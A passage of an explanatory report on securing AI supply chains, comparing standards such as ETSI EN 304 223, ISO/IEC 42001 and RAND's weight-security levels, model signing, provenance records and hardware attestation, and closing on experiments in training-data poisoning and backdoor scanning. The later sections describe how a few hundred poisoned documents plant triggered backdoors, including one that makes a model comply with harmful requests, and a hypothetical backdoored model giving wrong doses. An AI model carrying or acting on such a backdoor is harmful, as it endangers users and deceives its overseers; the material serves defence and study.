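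- Provision 5.2.3-2: an operator that chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured model or component must be able to justify the choice in writing. ETSI's example of a justification is that no other supplier existed. The provision does not forbid the choice.
- Provision 5.2.3-2.1: in that case the developer and operator carry out a risk assessment and put mitigating controls in place.
- Provision 5.2.3-2.2: the operator shares this documentation with end-users in an accessible way. This is unusually open. If the hospital's vendor had used an undocumented model, it would have to tell the people using the assistant.
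- Provision 5.2.3-3: developers and operators re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. They choose the evaluations, and ETSI sets no pass mark.
- Provision 5.2.3-4: operators tell end-users before they update a model.

Several provisions elsewhere in the standard also affect suppliers. A company that uses an external component must assess its AI-specific risks and carry out due diligence (5.1.2-4). Developers must publish cryptographic hashes, a kind of checksum that is very hard to forge, for the model components they release (5.2.4-1.2). They must also record how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it (5.2.4-2). ETSI's reason is that poisoning will probably be discovered after training, if at all. The standard recommends, but does not require, recording the web address and date (5.2.4-2.1), which would let a developer check whether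 a dataset reported as poisoned was among its own.

The provisions are weaker where they concern another company's conduct. A developer or operator that works with an external provider "shall" carry out due diligence but only "should" ensure that the provider follows the standard (5.1.2-7). An operator "should" obtain assurance that outside parties can handle the AI risks they are responsible for (5.1.3-3). Customers of a cloud service "should" ensure that their contracts support compliance (5.2.2-6). A company could therefore conform to EN 304 223 without putting any security duties into a supplier contract. On this one point, members of the Trusted Tech Alliance have promised more than the standard requires by committing to "contractually binding" assurances.

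ETSI probably had practical reasons for making these three provisions recommendations rather than requirements. A small developer can't dictate terms to a cloud platform, so it couldn't meet a strict requirement. That reason doesn't apply to the alliance's large members, which could commit in one sentence to adopting the standard and treating the three recommendations as requirements.

The standard also leaves out some suppliers. ETSI lists five groups that make up the AI supply chain: developers, system operators, data custodians, end-users and affected entities. In the hospital's case, the model host is a developer and the vendor is an operator. The accelerator maker and a volunteer who maintains a software package fit none of the five groups. The cloud platform appears mainly as a party to other companies' contracts. The principle on infrastructure covers access rights, separate development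 environments and incident plans, but none of the 13 principles mentions chips or firmware.

EN 304 223 does not create a certificate. ETSI points to a companion document, TS 104 216, on assessing conformity, and a company could hire an assessor to use it. Without an assessor, a company's statement that its system conforms to the standard is a self-declaration.

### Other texts on AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews through which an organisation governs its AI work. Independent bodies can certify a company against it. The standard's controls include some on data provenance and supplier relations.

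The supplier control requires the organisation to have a process for ensuring that what it buys fits its own approach to the responsible use of AI. The certifier can check that the process exists and that staff follow it, but the organisation largely decides what to demand of suppliers. Two certified companies could therefore ask very different things of the same dataset supplier. The alliance's principles have much the same problem, but without an auditor.

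NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A, 2024) gives developers more technical detail. It adds AI-specific tasks to NIST's general framework for secure software development. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, notes that it addresses companies that produce models, build systems from them or acquire those systems. The document's recommendations include securing code storage, tracking a model's versions and ancestry, and settling which organisation is responsible for what. NIST does not offer certification for it.

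NIST lists SP 800-218A as final, although it wrote the document to support a presidential order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The document builds on version 1.1 of the general framework. NIST published a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025, and its news page, updated on 12 November 2026, lists no final version of 1.2. A contract that cites SP 800-218A should therefore say which version of the framework applies.

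NIST is also preparing a guide that applies its widely used Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. One of the profile's three themes, securing the components of AI systems, includes AI supply chains and infrastructure (Betancourt, 2026, *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance*). The profile offers considerations and priorities instead of fixed requirements, and it is voluntary for most organisations.

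NIST discussed the draft at a workshop in January, where participants asked how stable the profile would be over time. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May, but the profile was still unsettled in mid-November 2026. The project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, had by then replaced "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, in most places, while the draft kept its old title. The page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments", so no company can sensibly promise to conform to the profile yet.

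The joint guidance from eight governments' agencies isn't a standard either, but it is more useful for buying than most standards. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, as published by NCSC New Zealand, pairs each risk with a question for vendors, such as how they know that nobody has tampered with their training data. Its advice on bills of materials also goes further than ETSI's. But each organisation decides which measures to adopt, so a company could follow the guidance in good faith and do little.

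### Cloud services

ISO/IEC 27017 adapts general security controls to the cloud, with separate guidance for the customer and the provider. It also adds several cloud-specific controls, including ones for how the two divide responsibilities, how the provider separates one customer's virtual machines from another's, and what happens to a customer's data when the contract ends. Certifiers usually assess it together with ISO 27001.

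ISO/IEC 27017 also covers a cloud provider's suppliers. A provider that relies on other cloud services should keep its customers' level of security at least as high as promised. It should also give its suppliers security objectives and ask them to manage their risks accordingly. This is a useful way to pass security expectations on to suppliers, but the standard is a code of practice, so these are recommendations.

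The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a Cloud Controls Matrix with a section on supply chains. Its controls for providers include keeping an inventory of their supply chain relationships and applying the shared responsibility model along the chain. In 2025 the association added an AI Controls Matrix that also covers models and training data. Providers can enter the association's public register with either a self-assessment or an outside assessor's report, so customers need to check which kind of entry a provider has.

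The cloud standards are strongest on the service the customer rents. They cover the underlying chips mostly through general requirements to manage suppliers and assets.

### RAND's security levels for model weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels according to which attackers a developer could stop from stealing its model weights.

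At the first level, a developer can probably stop amateurs. At the second, it can stop opportunistic professional attackers. The third level covers criminal syndicates and insiders, the fourth covers routine operations by the most capable state organisations, and the fifth covers those organisations' top-priority operations. Each level has suggested measures.

Because RAND defines each security level by the attacker it should stop, customers can understand a developer's claim more easily than they could from a list of controls. "We are at level three" means that the developer believes a criminal gang would fail. Someone still has to test that belief, and RAND does not certify anyone. The levels also come from one research team rather than a recognised standards body, and the link between each set of measures and the attacker it should stop rests mainly on expert judgement.

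The paper lists supply chain attacks among the main ways of stealing model weights, alongside stolen passwords, bribed staff and physical break-ins. An attacker might get in through outside code that the developer uses or through a vendor's equipment. The paper recommends confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted or isolated even while working on it. For the highest security level, it calls for new hardware that would let users query a model while keeping its weights inside the device. To provide either protection, a developer needs an accelerator maker willing to build the feature and a cloud platform willing to offer it.

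The levels cover very little besides confidentiality. A developer could reach level five by protecting its model from theft, even if it had trained that model on poisoned data. The levels do not apply to weights that a developer has published.

### What the texts cover together

The following table shows how each text covers the six components from the Australian scheme. "Specific" means the text contains provisions written for that component, "general" means only broader provisions apply, and "none" means the component is outside the text's stated scope or subject matter. These ratings are judgements, and a reader could reasonably rate several entries one step higher or lower.

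| Text | Training data | Models | Software | Infrastructure | Hardware | Third-party services | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-161 | General | General | Specific | General | Specific | Specific | No |
| ISO/IEC 27036 | General | General | Specific | Specific (cloud) | Specific | Specific | Rarely |
| O-TTPS (ISO/IEC 20243) | None | General, if part of a product | Specific | None for hosting | Specific | General | Yes |
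| SCS 9001 | None | None | Specific | General | Specific | General | Yes |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Specific | Specific | General | Specific | None | Specific, mostly "should" | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Specific | Specific | General | General | General | Specific | Yes |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Specific | Specific | Specific | General | None | General | No |
| ISO/IEC 27017 | None | None | General | Specific | General | Specific | With ISO 27001 |
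| Cloud Security Alliance matrices | Specific (AI matrix) | Specific (AI matrix) | Specific | Specific | General | Specific | Yes, or self-assessment |
| RAND's levels | None | Specific (theft) | General | Specific | Specific | General | No |

No text has a specific entry in all six columns. The texts written for AI have little on hardware, and those with the most on hardware have little or nothing on training data. An alliance member that runs a cloud platform and sells AI models would need at least two texts. EN 304 223 and O-TTPS would be a reasonable pair, since the first covers the AI system and the second covers the products it runs on. The member would still need something like ISO/IEC 27017 for operating the cloud platform.

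The gaps could be smaller in practice than they look here. A competent auditor working under a general standard may well ask about firmware even though no provision names it. But a company that wants to avoid the question can point out that no provision requires an answer, and a customer has no way of knowing whether the auditor asked.

### An open model on rented processors

Suppose the hospital's vendor stops paying for a hosted model and instead downloads an open model, one with publicly available weights, from a sharing site. It trains the model a little further on its own records of patient conversations and runs it on accelerators rented by the hour. The vendor has promised the hospital to conform to EN 304 223. In ETSI's terms, it is now a system operator, and also a developer because it has adapted the model.

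Under the ETSI standard, a vendor that builds on an open-source model must assess the risks and carry out due diligence. If the model is poorly documented, the vendor must justify using it, add safeguards and share the paperwork with end-users. The standard also expects the original developer to have recorded where its public training data came from, but the developer isn't obliged to follow the standard. ETSI notes that some duties for developers apply less well to systems involving open-source models. The contract clauses in NIST's manual and ISO/IEC 27036 also help little, because the vendor may have accepted a licence but has no supplier agreement to which it could add a security duty.

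A conforming developer publishes a hash of the model file, which the vendor can compare with the hash of the file it downloads. No provision explicitly requires the vendor to do this, although ETSI's general duty to "authenticate" assets probably covers it. Volunteers often repackage popular models in smaller versions that run on cheaper processors. A repackaged file has a different hash, so the vendor can't check it against the original developer's hash and has to trust a volunteer it doesn't know, who may not have published one. Under ETSI's definitions, the volunteer is arguably also a developer with the same duties, but is quite likely unaware of this.

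The joint guidance covers model loading better than EN 304 223 does, because it includes advice on file formats that can't execute code, while the standard has no provision on file formats. NCSC New Zealand also warns that attackers can hide pieces of malware in the weights or in a file's metadata, where antivirus software may not look.

The vendor must then re-run evaluations. Suppose the original developer reported 820 correct answers on a test of 1,000 medical questions, and the vendor gets 790. The drop of three percentage points might come from chance, the repackaging or tampering. ETSI requires the vendor to run the test but doesn't specify how large a drop would oblige it to reject the model. The vendor therefore conforms whether it accepts or rejects the model, and one with a deadline might not investigate the drop.

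ETSI is stricter about the further training. Training data that isn't public may be present only in training and development environments, which must be separate and give each user only the access they need. The vendor therefore can't leave the patient conversations on the machine that answers patients' questions. The vendor must also protect the conversations against unauthorised access, and check and clean them before use.

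The model needs other software to run, including a program that serves its answers, drivers for the accelerators and perhaps a hundred packages that outsiders maintain. The vendor must follow "secure software supply chain processes", and SP 800-218A could help it decide what those are. The vendor can list the packages and check them for known flaws. But a volunteer who maintains a package has made no commitment to the vendor or anyone else, and no standard in the table changes that. The vendor has to check the packages itself, pay someone else to do it or accept the risk.

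A vendor that rents accelerators has a contract with the cloud provider. The provider may hold certificates that include ISO/IEC 27017, and the vendor should check that they cover the service it is renting, since a certificate for ordinary servers might not cover accelerators. ETSI recommends that the contract support the vendor's own compliance. A small vendor will probably get the provider's standard terms, but it still conforms if those terms don't offer this support, because ETSI recommends it and doesn't require it. If the provider is reselling capacity from another company's data centre, the vendor's contract doesn't bind that company.

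EN 304 223 does not cover the accelerator chip or its firmware. The cloud provider could have bought the server from a maker with an O-TTPS certificate, and it could require its suppliers to follow NIST's manual. Both would lower the vendor's risk, but both are between the provider and its suppliers, and the vendor has no right to know about either. The vendor could meet every mandatory requirement in EN 304 223 and still send patients' messages through an accelerator with altered firmware.

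Once the assistant is running, the vendor must log what users and the system do, and it should watch the logs for odd behaviour. It must tell users before it changes the model. When it gives up the rented machines, it must involve whoever controls the data and securely delete what was on them, though it can delete only as much as the provider's systems allow.

Suppose that six months later the original developer discovers that part of its training data was poisoned. Under ETSI's provisions, a developer must tell system operators about AI threats that it can't resolve, so that they can protect their systems. This is simple for a hosted model, because the host has a list of paying customers, but the developer of an open model usually has only a download count. The developer can post a warning on the sharing site, but no provision requires the vendor to check the site again after downloading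 the model.

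## What signatures, inventories and hardware checks can prove

The poisoned open model that the vendor downloaded would pass any hash check, because it is exactly the file that the developer released. Many technical checks similarly establish a narrow fact, often with near certainty, that is easy to mistake for a broader one.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project whose contributors include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of claim that a developer can sign, which concern a model's integrity ("this model has this hash"), provenance ("this model came from this process and these inputs") and properties ("this model scored 82% on this test"). Each claim is qualified by "as attested by identity A", so a valid signature shows that A made the claim and that nobody has changed it since. Buyers must still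 decide whether to believe A, and CoSAI expects them to trust A less if a claim turns out to be false.

### Signing a model

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, a settings file and a tokenizer, which converts text into the units the model works with. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that covers all of these files with one signature. It works as follows:

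1. The developer computes a hash of each file.
2. The developer lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. The developer signs the manifest with a private key and stores the signature separately, so the model files stay as they were.
4. The buyer checks the signature with the matching public key, and checks that the key belongs to the expected developer.
5. The buyer computes the hash of each downloaded file again and compares it with the manifest.

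Suppose the vendor downloads a model in four files and gets the following result. The hashes are shortened here.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the vendor's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, part 1 | 4be1…907a | 4be1…907a |
| Weights, part 2 | a07c…3d52 | e519…f86b |
| Tokenizer | 71d8…c04e | 71d8…c04e |
| Settings | 0c36…b91f | 0c36…b91f |

If someone at the download site changes a single byte in a file, its hash is completely different and the check fails. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025) blocked a file with one altered byte this way in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*.

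If the attacker put the new hash into the manifest, the developer's signature would no longer match. The attacker could also sign the new manifest with their own key. That signature would be valid, so the vendor would notice the fraud only if it had specified whose signature it required. The tool described in *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open source signing project Sigstore, therefore checks a signature against a named identity and the service that verifies that identity.

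Now suppose nobody tampers with the download, but a year earlier an outsider planted 300 harmful examples in the developer's training data. The trained model recommends a wrong dose whenever a message contains a certain odd phrase. Unaware of this, the developer hashes the files, signs the manifest and publishes the model. All four hashes match and the signature belongs to the right developer. The result is correct, because the vendor does have the developer's model, but a patient may still get the wrong dose.

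A signature protects a model only after it is signed. An employee could swap the weights after training but before publication, so CoSAI advises developers to sign as early as possible and to add a second signed statement when they publish. It also advises buyers to check the signature right after downloading the model and, ideally, again just before loading it.

A valid signature doesn't show that a model is current. If the developer later discovers that the model was poisoned, the old signature will still pass, and the vendor won't learn of the withdrawal from the signature check unless it also consults a list of withdrawn models. An attacker may also add a file that the manifest doesn't list, and a tool that checks only the listed files won't detect it.

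CoSAI writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. That claim is fair for buyers who check both the signature and the signer. Its suggestion that signing makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" is much harder to accept, because in the poisoning example the signature would mainly help the hospital prove whose model it was.

### Recording how a model was made

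A developer can also publish a record of how it produced a file. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa") is an industry specification for such records. The record, or provenance, identifies the platform that built the software, the process it used and the main inputs. The levels in SLSA's *Build* track depend on how hard the record is to forge:

- Level 0 has no requirements.
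- Level 1 requires a record. It helps developers catch mistakes, but anyone can easily forge it.
- Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to produce and sign the record, which protects against tampering after the build.
- Level 3 requires the platform to isolate builds from one another and to keep its signing keys out of reach of the developer's own build steps. This protects against tampering during the build, including by the developer's staff.

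A buyer compares the record with what they expected, such as the official source code and a particular platform. If everything matches, the buyer knows that the platform reports having built this file from these inputs. The buyer still has to trust the platform, which in SLSA includes its software, its hardware and the people who run it.

CoSAI cites the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds as a case of leaked signing keys. It recommends short-lived certificates, which would be of little use to a thief because they soon expire. SLSA attributes the same attack to a compromised build platform that inserted malicious code during each build. If SLSA is right, shorter-lived certificates would not have helped much, because the company would have signed the malicious software itself.

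in-toto, an open source framework whose record format SLSA recommends, can connect several steps. The project's owner signs a layout, which is a plan of the steps and of who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record with the hashes of the files that went in, as the in-toto documentation describes, and of the files that came out. A verifier then checks the owner's signature, the plan's expiry date, the signers, the commands they used and whether the files fit together.

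A developer might plan to clean the data, train a model, and compress its weights. If someone swaps the dataset after cleaning, the training input no longer matches the cleaning output, and the check fails. But if the raw data already contained harmful examples and the cleaning step missed them, the records still match and the check passes.

Google (2023) proposed using SLSA for models, and most of the framework applies to them. The training cluster takes the place of the build platform, and the inputs are the datasets, any earlier model and the software libraries. A level 3 record would make it hard for one of the developer's employees to train on a different dataset and hide it.

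SLSA traces software back to its source, which it defines as something that people wrote or reviewed. This starting point carries over less well to AI models, because nobody has read a training set of several billion documents the way a reviewer can read a 5,000-line program. A vendor may use the record to find the right dataset and still know little more about what the model learned.

The level also applies to only one build. The vendor could take a model of unknown origin, train it a little further on a level 3 platform and truthfully claim level 3 for the result. SLSA's designers chose this because otherwise no product could reach a level until everything it depends on had reached that level too. A buyer who wants to know about the original model has to look for that model's own record.

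### Bills of materials for models and datasets

Most bills of materials use one of two formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. Version 3.0 of SPDX has fields for AI models, including the type of model, how the developer trained it, its test results, its known limitations and whether the training used sensitive personal data. Separate fields for datasets cover size, collection method, preparation and known bias. SPDX can also record which datasets a developer used to train or test a model.

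CycloneDX treats a model as a type of component, which can have a name, version, hash, licence and list of ancestors like any other. The format adds a "model card" with fields for the model's task, architecture, datasets, performance and limitations.

A short entry for the hospital's assistant might look like this in simplified CycloneDX terms:

| Field | Sample entry | What the hospital could check |
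|---|---|---|
| Name and version | ward-chat 1.4 | Whether the contract names the same version |
| Hash | 5d20…e7c1 | The file, if the vendor hands it over |
| Ancestor | open-med-8b, version 2.0 | Whether such a model exists, but hardly whether the vendor used it |
| Dataset | 40,000 patient conversations | Very little without access to the vendor's data |
| Performance | 81% on 1,000 medical questions | The score, by running the test again |
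| Limitation | Not tested on doses for children | Whether the hospital's own use avoids this |

If the vendor signs this entry, the hospital knows who wrote it and which file it describes. The vendor may still have left out a dataset or named the wrong ancestor, by accident or on purpose. Nathanson and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory drew up their own detailed bill of materials for AI and found that many entries depended on publishers' statements that nobody could verify.

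The list is most useful after something has gone wrong. If the developer of open-med-8b announces that the model's training data was poisoned, the hospital can search its lists for the model's name and find the affected assistant within minutes. The search would miss the assistant if its entry listed the wrong ancestor model.

The choice of inventory format may make some difference. In October 2025, Nathanson and colleagues compared SPDX and CycloneDX with the fields in their own framework for scanning models. SPDX matched well on identity and test results, while CycloneDX had little overlap. That is a bit surprising, since CycloneDX includes a model card, but it may be partly because the team was looking for security evidence, such as logs of blocked files and results of tests for backdoors.

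### From the root of trust to confidential computing

A vendor cannot verify a rented machine just by checking every file it loads there. Hardware checks are meant to verify the machine itself. They begin with the root of trust, the component that must work correctly for any later check to be reliable. It is usually a small circuit that holds a secret key and has start-up code that nobody can change after manufacture.

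In measured boot, the root of trust runs first when the machine starts. It computes a hash of the next piece of start-up software and stores the result before letting that software run. That software does the same for the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. Unlike verified boot, measured boot doesn't stop any software from running. Many machines use both.

A security chip combines the hashes into one running value:

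new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece of software)

Suppose malicious firmware starts third in this sequence. The second piece measures it before any of its code runs, so its hash is already part of the running value when it starts. The firmware can add measurements, but it can't remove its own. To do that, it would have to find inputs that bring the running value back to the clean one, and nobody knows a practical way to find them with a good hash function.

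Remote attestation lets a customer see the result from a distance. The customer sends the machine a random number, and the chip signs a report containing that number and the running value. The number prevents the machine from reusing a report made before any tampering. The customer then checks that the chip's manufacturer certified the signing key, and that the running value matches the value that approved firmware and software should produce.

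A successful check shows that a genuine chip from this manufacturer has just reported starting up with this software. The vendor whose rented accelerator had altered firmware would have a good chance of noticing if the accelerator supports attestation and somebody altered the firmware after the manufacturer approved it. As with the poisoned model, the check would miss malicious code that an engineer at the manufacturer added before approval, because the firmware's hash would be on the list of approved values. Attestation can also miss an attacker who breaks into the software while it is running, because the start-up measurements stay the same.

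Confidential computing, which the RAND researchers recommended for protecting model weights, builds on this. The vendor can encrypt the patient conversations and release the key only to a machine whose report is correct. The cloud provider's administrators then can't read the conversations, even though they control the machine. They can still switch the machine off, so confidential computing doesn't guarantee that the service stays available.

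All of this depends on the manufacturer, because the vendor assumes that the chip has no exploitable flaw and that the manufacturer has kept its keys secret and been honest about which firmware it has approved. For AI accelerators the manufacturer is often Nvidia, which is not in the Trusted Tech Alliance, so even a cloud platform that is a member would rely on a non-member for its attestation.

The other big assumption is that physical access to the server is controlled. Someone who opens the server in the provider's building could attach equipment to the memory or to the connections between chips. Chip makers often exclude at least some of these attacks from what they claim to stop, and researchers have shown that some of them work. Confidential computing therefore protects better against a remote attacker or a curious administrator than against a technician with the right tools and a few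 hours alone with the machine. A standard report doesn't usually reveal the machine's location, so the vendor can't rule out that a genuine chip is running in a building with weaker physical security.

Developers could use the same checks to support provenance records. The abstract of a talk listed by OpenSSF (2026) for 6 October describes an operational system that combines attestation of the training environment with SLSA records and signatures, but it gives no figures. If the approach works, a buyer would have evidence from the chip about what ran on the cluster as well as the developer's own account, though the chip evidence could not establish whether the training data was sound.

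### Three reasons why AI might be different

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) argues that the integrity mechanisms of ordinary software do not transfer to AI. The two researchers, from KTH in Stockholm, first measured 48 open source projects that a company might use to build and run an AI system, a selection they describe as representative rather than exhaustive. These projects depend on 11,508 packages in total. For every line of code the company chooses directly, it also takes in nearly four more. The counts show how much code a company takes on trust, but the paper bases its case against conventional defences on three other arguments.

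Training is non-deterministic, so an outsider can't check a model for tampering by repeating the training and comparing hashes. That check works for some ordinary software, where repeating the build from the same source gives an identical file and a different hash means something is wrong. Two training runs with the same data and settings produce different weights, because tiny rounding differences between processors add up over millions of steps. An attacker who controls the training cluster can produce a backdoored model with a flawless record. Cesarano and Monperrus write that SLSA and in-toto don't close this gap but "relocate it", from the file to whoever signs the record.

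Their second argument concerns behavioural coupling, meaning that some parts work properly only with one exact version of another part. An adapter, a small add-on that adjusts a model, needs the exact model it was trained on. A search index works only with the model that created it. A prompt may rely on answers in a certain format. Ordinary package lists do not enforce these links, and a mismatch usually causes worse answers rather than an error message.

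Coupling is hardest to manage when another company hosts the model. In one study, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months. Customers could not return to the earlier version.

The third argument is that a model may have several parents, each with parents of its own, because a developer can average the weights of several models into one or train a small model to imitate a larger one. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that SLSA and in-toto can't represent this ancestry, because they were designed for deterministic steps with a single parent. In December 2023, Stanford researchers identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion images with captions. They recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible, but nobody had a list of those models.

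### A gate for incoming models

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, are more optimistic about existing tools. They propose a gate that every model, dataset or package must pass before a company uses it. The developer supplies signed claims about training, including the data, code, software versions and settings, and ties them to the hash of the finished model. The developer also supplies a CycloneDX bill of materials with claims about the release, such as the file format, scan results and the permissions the model needs.

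The gate checks the file format, signatures and records, and scans for malicious code. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the item and logs the reasons. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model that has no known signer and is in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. If the company also loads the model in an isolated test environment and detects an unexpected network connection, the gate blocks it.

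Tan and colleagues' position paper plans tests but reports no results. One planned measure is the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100%, so this figure will mean little without a count of false alarms, which is also planned.

The gate does not solve the problem of non-determinism. Nobody repeats the training, and some claims, such as the settings, contain only a hash of the details. The hash prevents the developer from changing the claimed details later, but the buyer can't read them from it. The buyer still relies on the developer and its training platform, much as Cesarano and Monperrus say.

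The contrast between AI and ordinary software is too sharp, though. SLSA does not require repeatable builds, and its specification acknowledges that some builds can't easily be made repeatable. A hospital that buys closed software has never been able to rebuild it. AI removes a check that some open source users had, but most commercial customers are no worse off in this respect.

As a partial remedy, Cesarano and Monperrus also suggest separating the repeatable steps, such as compressing a finished model, from the training. This would help the vendor that downloaded a volunteer's smaller version of an open model and had no trustworthy hash to compare it with. If the volunteer published the tool and settings, the vendor could compress the original developer's signed file in the same way and compare the hashes. It would then need to trust only the original developer and the tool.

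A gate can deal with some behavioural coupling. A company could record the hash of the model that an adapter needs and block any other combination. Tan and colleagues don't include such a rule, but it would fit easily into their design. A gate can't check a hosted model this way, because no file arrives. Even if the vendor signs and pins everything on its own side, the host can still change the model overnight. The vendor needs a contract that fixes the version and a way to check whether the host keeps to it.

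The SLSA and in-toto specifications allow a model to have several parents, contrary to the claim that they can handle only one. SLSA describes a supply chain as a graph in which a build can take in many files, and its provenance record has a list for them. An in-toto record also accepts a list of inputs, so a developer who merges three models can enter the hashes of all three. Ordinary programs have had many inputs for decades, as Cesarano and Monperrus' own description of a software build shows.

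Developers may leave entries out of that list, because SLSA requires only a best effort at completeness, even at level 3. Suppose the developer of one of the three parent models kept no record. If that parent was trained on LAION-5B, the company using the merged model could not learn this from the records. A draft for SLSA would let a company link its record of a package it takes in to the supplier's build record, but only if the supplier produces one. Tan and colleagues list six groups of training claims, none of which mentions a parent model.

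Cesarano and Monperrus make a stronger case about incentives. Developers may regard their training methods as trade secrets, or fear being sued over the data they used. A better file format won't remove these concerns, but large customers could make records of both a condition of purchase.

### Origin and behaviour

Suppose the vendor has to choose between two models. One comes from a well-known developer and has a valid signature, a level 3 record and a complete bill of materials, but it contains the backdoor that produces wrong doses. The other is an unsigned file from a student, and it works correctly. Every check of origin favours the first model, so the vendor would be right to choose it on the available evidence, even though patients would be worse off.

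Proof of origin is still useful because it rules out tampering by the download site or anyone else who handled the file after signing. It also lets the vendor identify whom to hold responsible, and which of its products to withdraw when a developer admits to a problem. The comparison between the two models seems so unfair only because the example reveals what is inside them.

Evidence about a model's behaviour has to come from testing it. If a developer signs its test results, the vendor can be sure that they belong to this model file and haven't changed since they were signed. The vendor still has to run the test itself to find out whether the results are true.

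Even an honestly run test can easily miss a backdoor in an AI assistant. If the trigger phrase appears in one message in a million, a test of 1,000 ordinary messages has about a 0.1% chance of including it. If the assistant then answers two million messages in its first year, it will receive the phrase about twice. An attacker who knows the phrase can send it at any time.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that scanning files can't reliably detect subtle backdoors. They also recommend limiting the damage by giving a model as few permissions as possible and restricting its access to files and the network. These limits would help against a model that tries to send patient records to an outsider, but not against one that gives a wrong dose, because the dose reaches the patient in an ordinary answer, which requires no special permission.

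## What controlled experiments show

In the hospital example, an outsider poisoned the model with 300 harmful training examples. Experiments suggest that this number is realistic for a simple backdoor, even in a training set of billions of words, although the researchers didn't test a backdoor that changes a medical dose.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

Earlier studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If so, large models would be fairly safe, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poisoned text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

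The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, a common ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

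Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish. A model that had learned the backdoor would produce gibberish when someone entered the phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

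The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The share of the training text follows from that:

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Poisoned share | Roughly one token in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

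The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not make the poisoning less effective. If an attacker needed to control 0.1% of the training data, poisoning the largest model would take about 155,000 documents of this length, rather than 250, which one person could plausibly write.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German. The other, introduced during fine-tuning (the shorter training that adapts a finished model), made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In the fine-tuning experiment, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The hospital's vendor fine-tunes an open model on patient conversations. If someone slipped poisoned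 conversations into that set, adding more genuine ones would probably not help much.

The main experiment falls short of an attack on a real product in two ways. Its backdoor produced gibberish, which is easy to notice, and a backdoor that alters one number in a sensible answer may need more or different examples. The researchers also placed the documents directly in the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past any filters the developer uses.

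The biggest gap is whether backdoors survive the later training that developers normally use to make a model helpful and safe. Souly and colleagues did not test this. They say they have not demonstrated a complete attack, and they describe earlier findings on survival as inconclusive. In their tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Developers can no longer assume that a large dataset protects them, but the experiments do not show that 250 web pages can corrupt any commercial chatbot.

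### Finding a backdoor in a downloaded model

A vendor that downloads a model usually can't see its training data, so any search for a backdoor has to start from the finished model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more developed attempts, a Microsoft scanner that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or what it sets off. The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them.

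1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marker that normally precedes a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It picks out strings of characters that recur across these outputs.
3. It places each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and measures the model's reaction. With a real trigger, the output tends to change sharply and become less varied, and the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
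4. It classifies the model according to how strongly the best candidates show these signs.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger phrase, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model they tested for this, a single token from a five-token trigger activated it about half the time.

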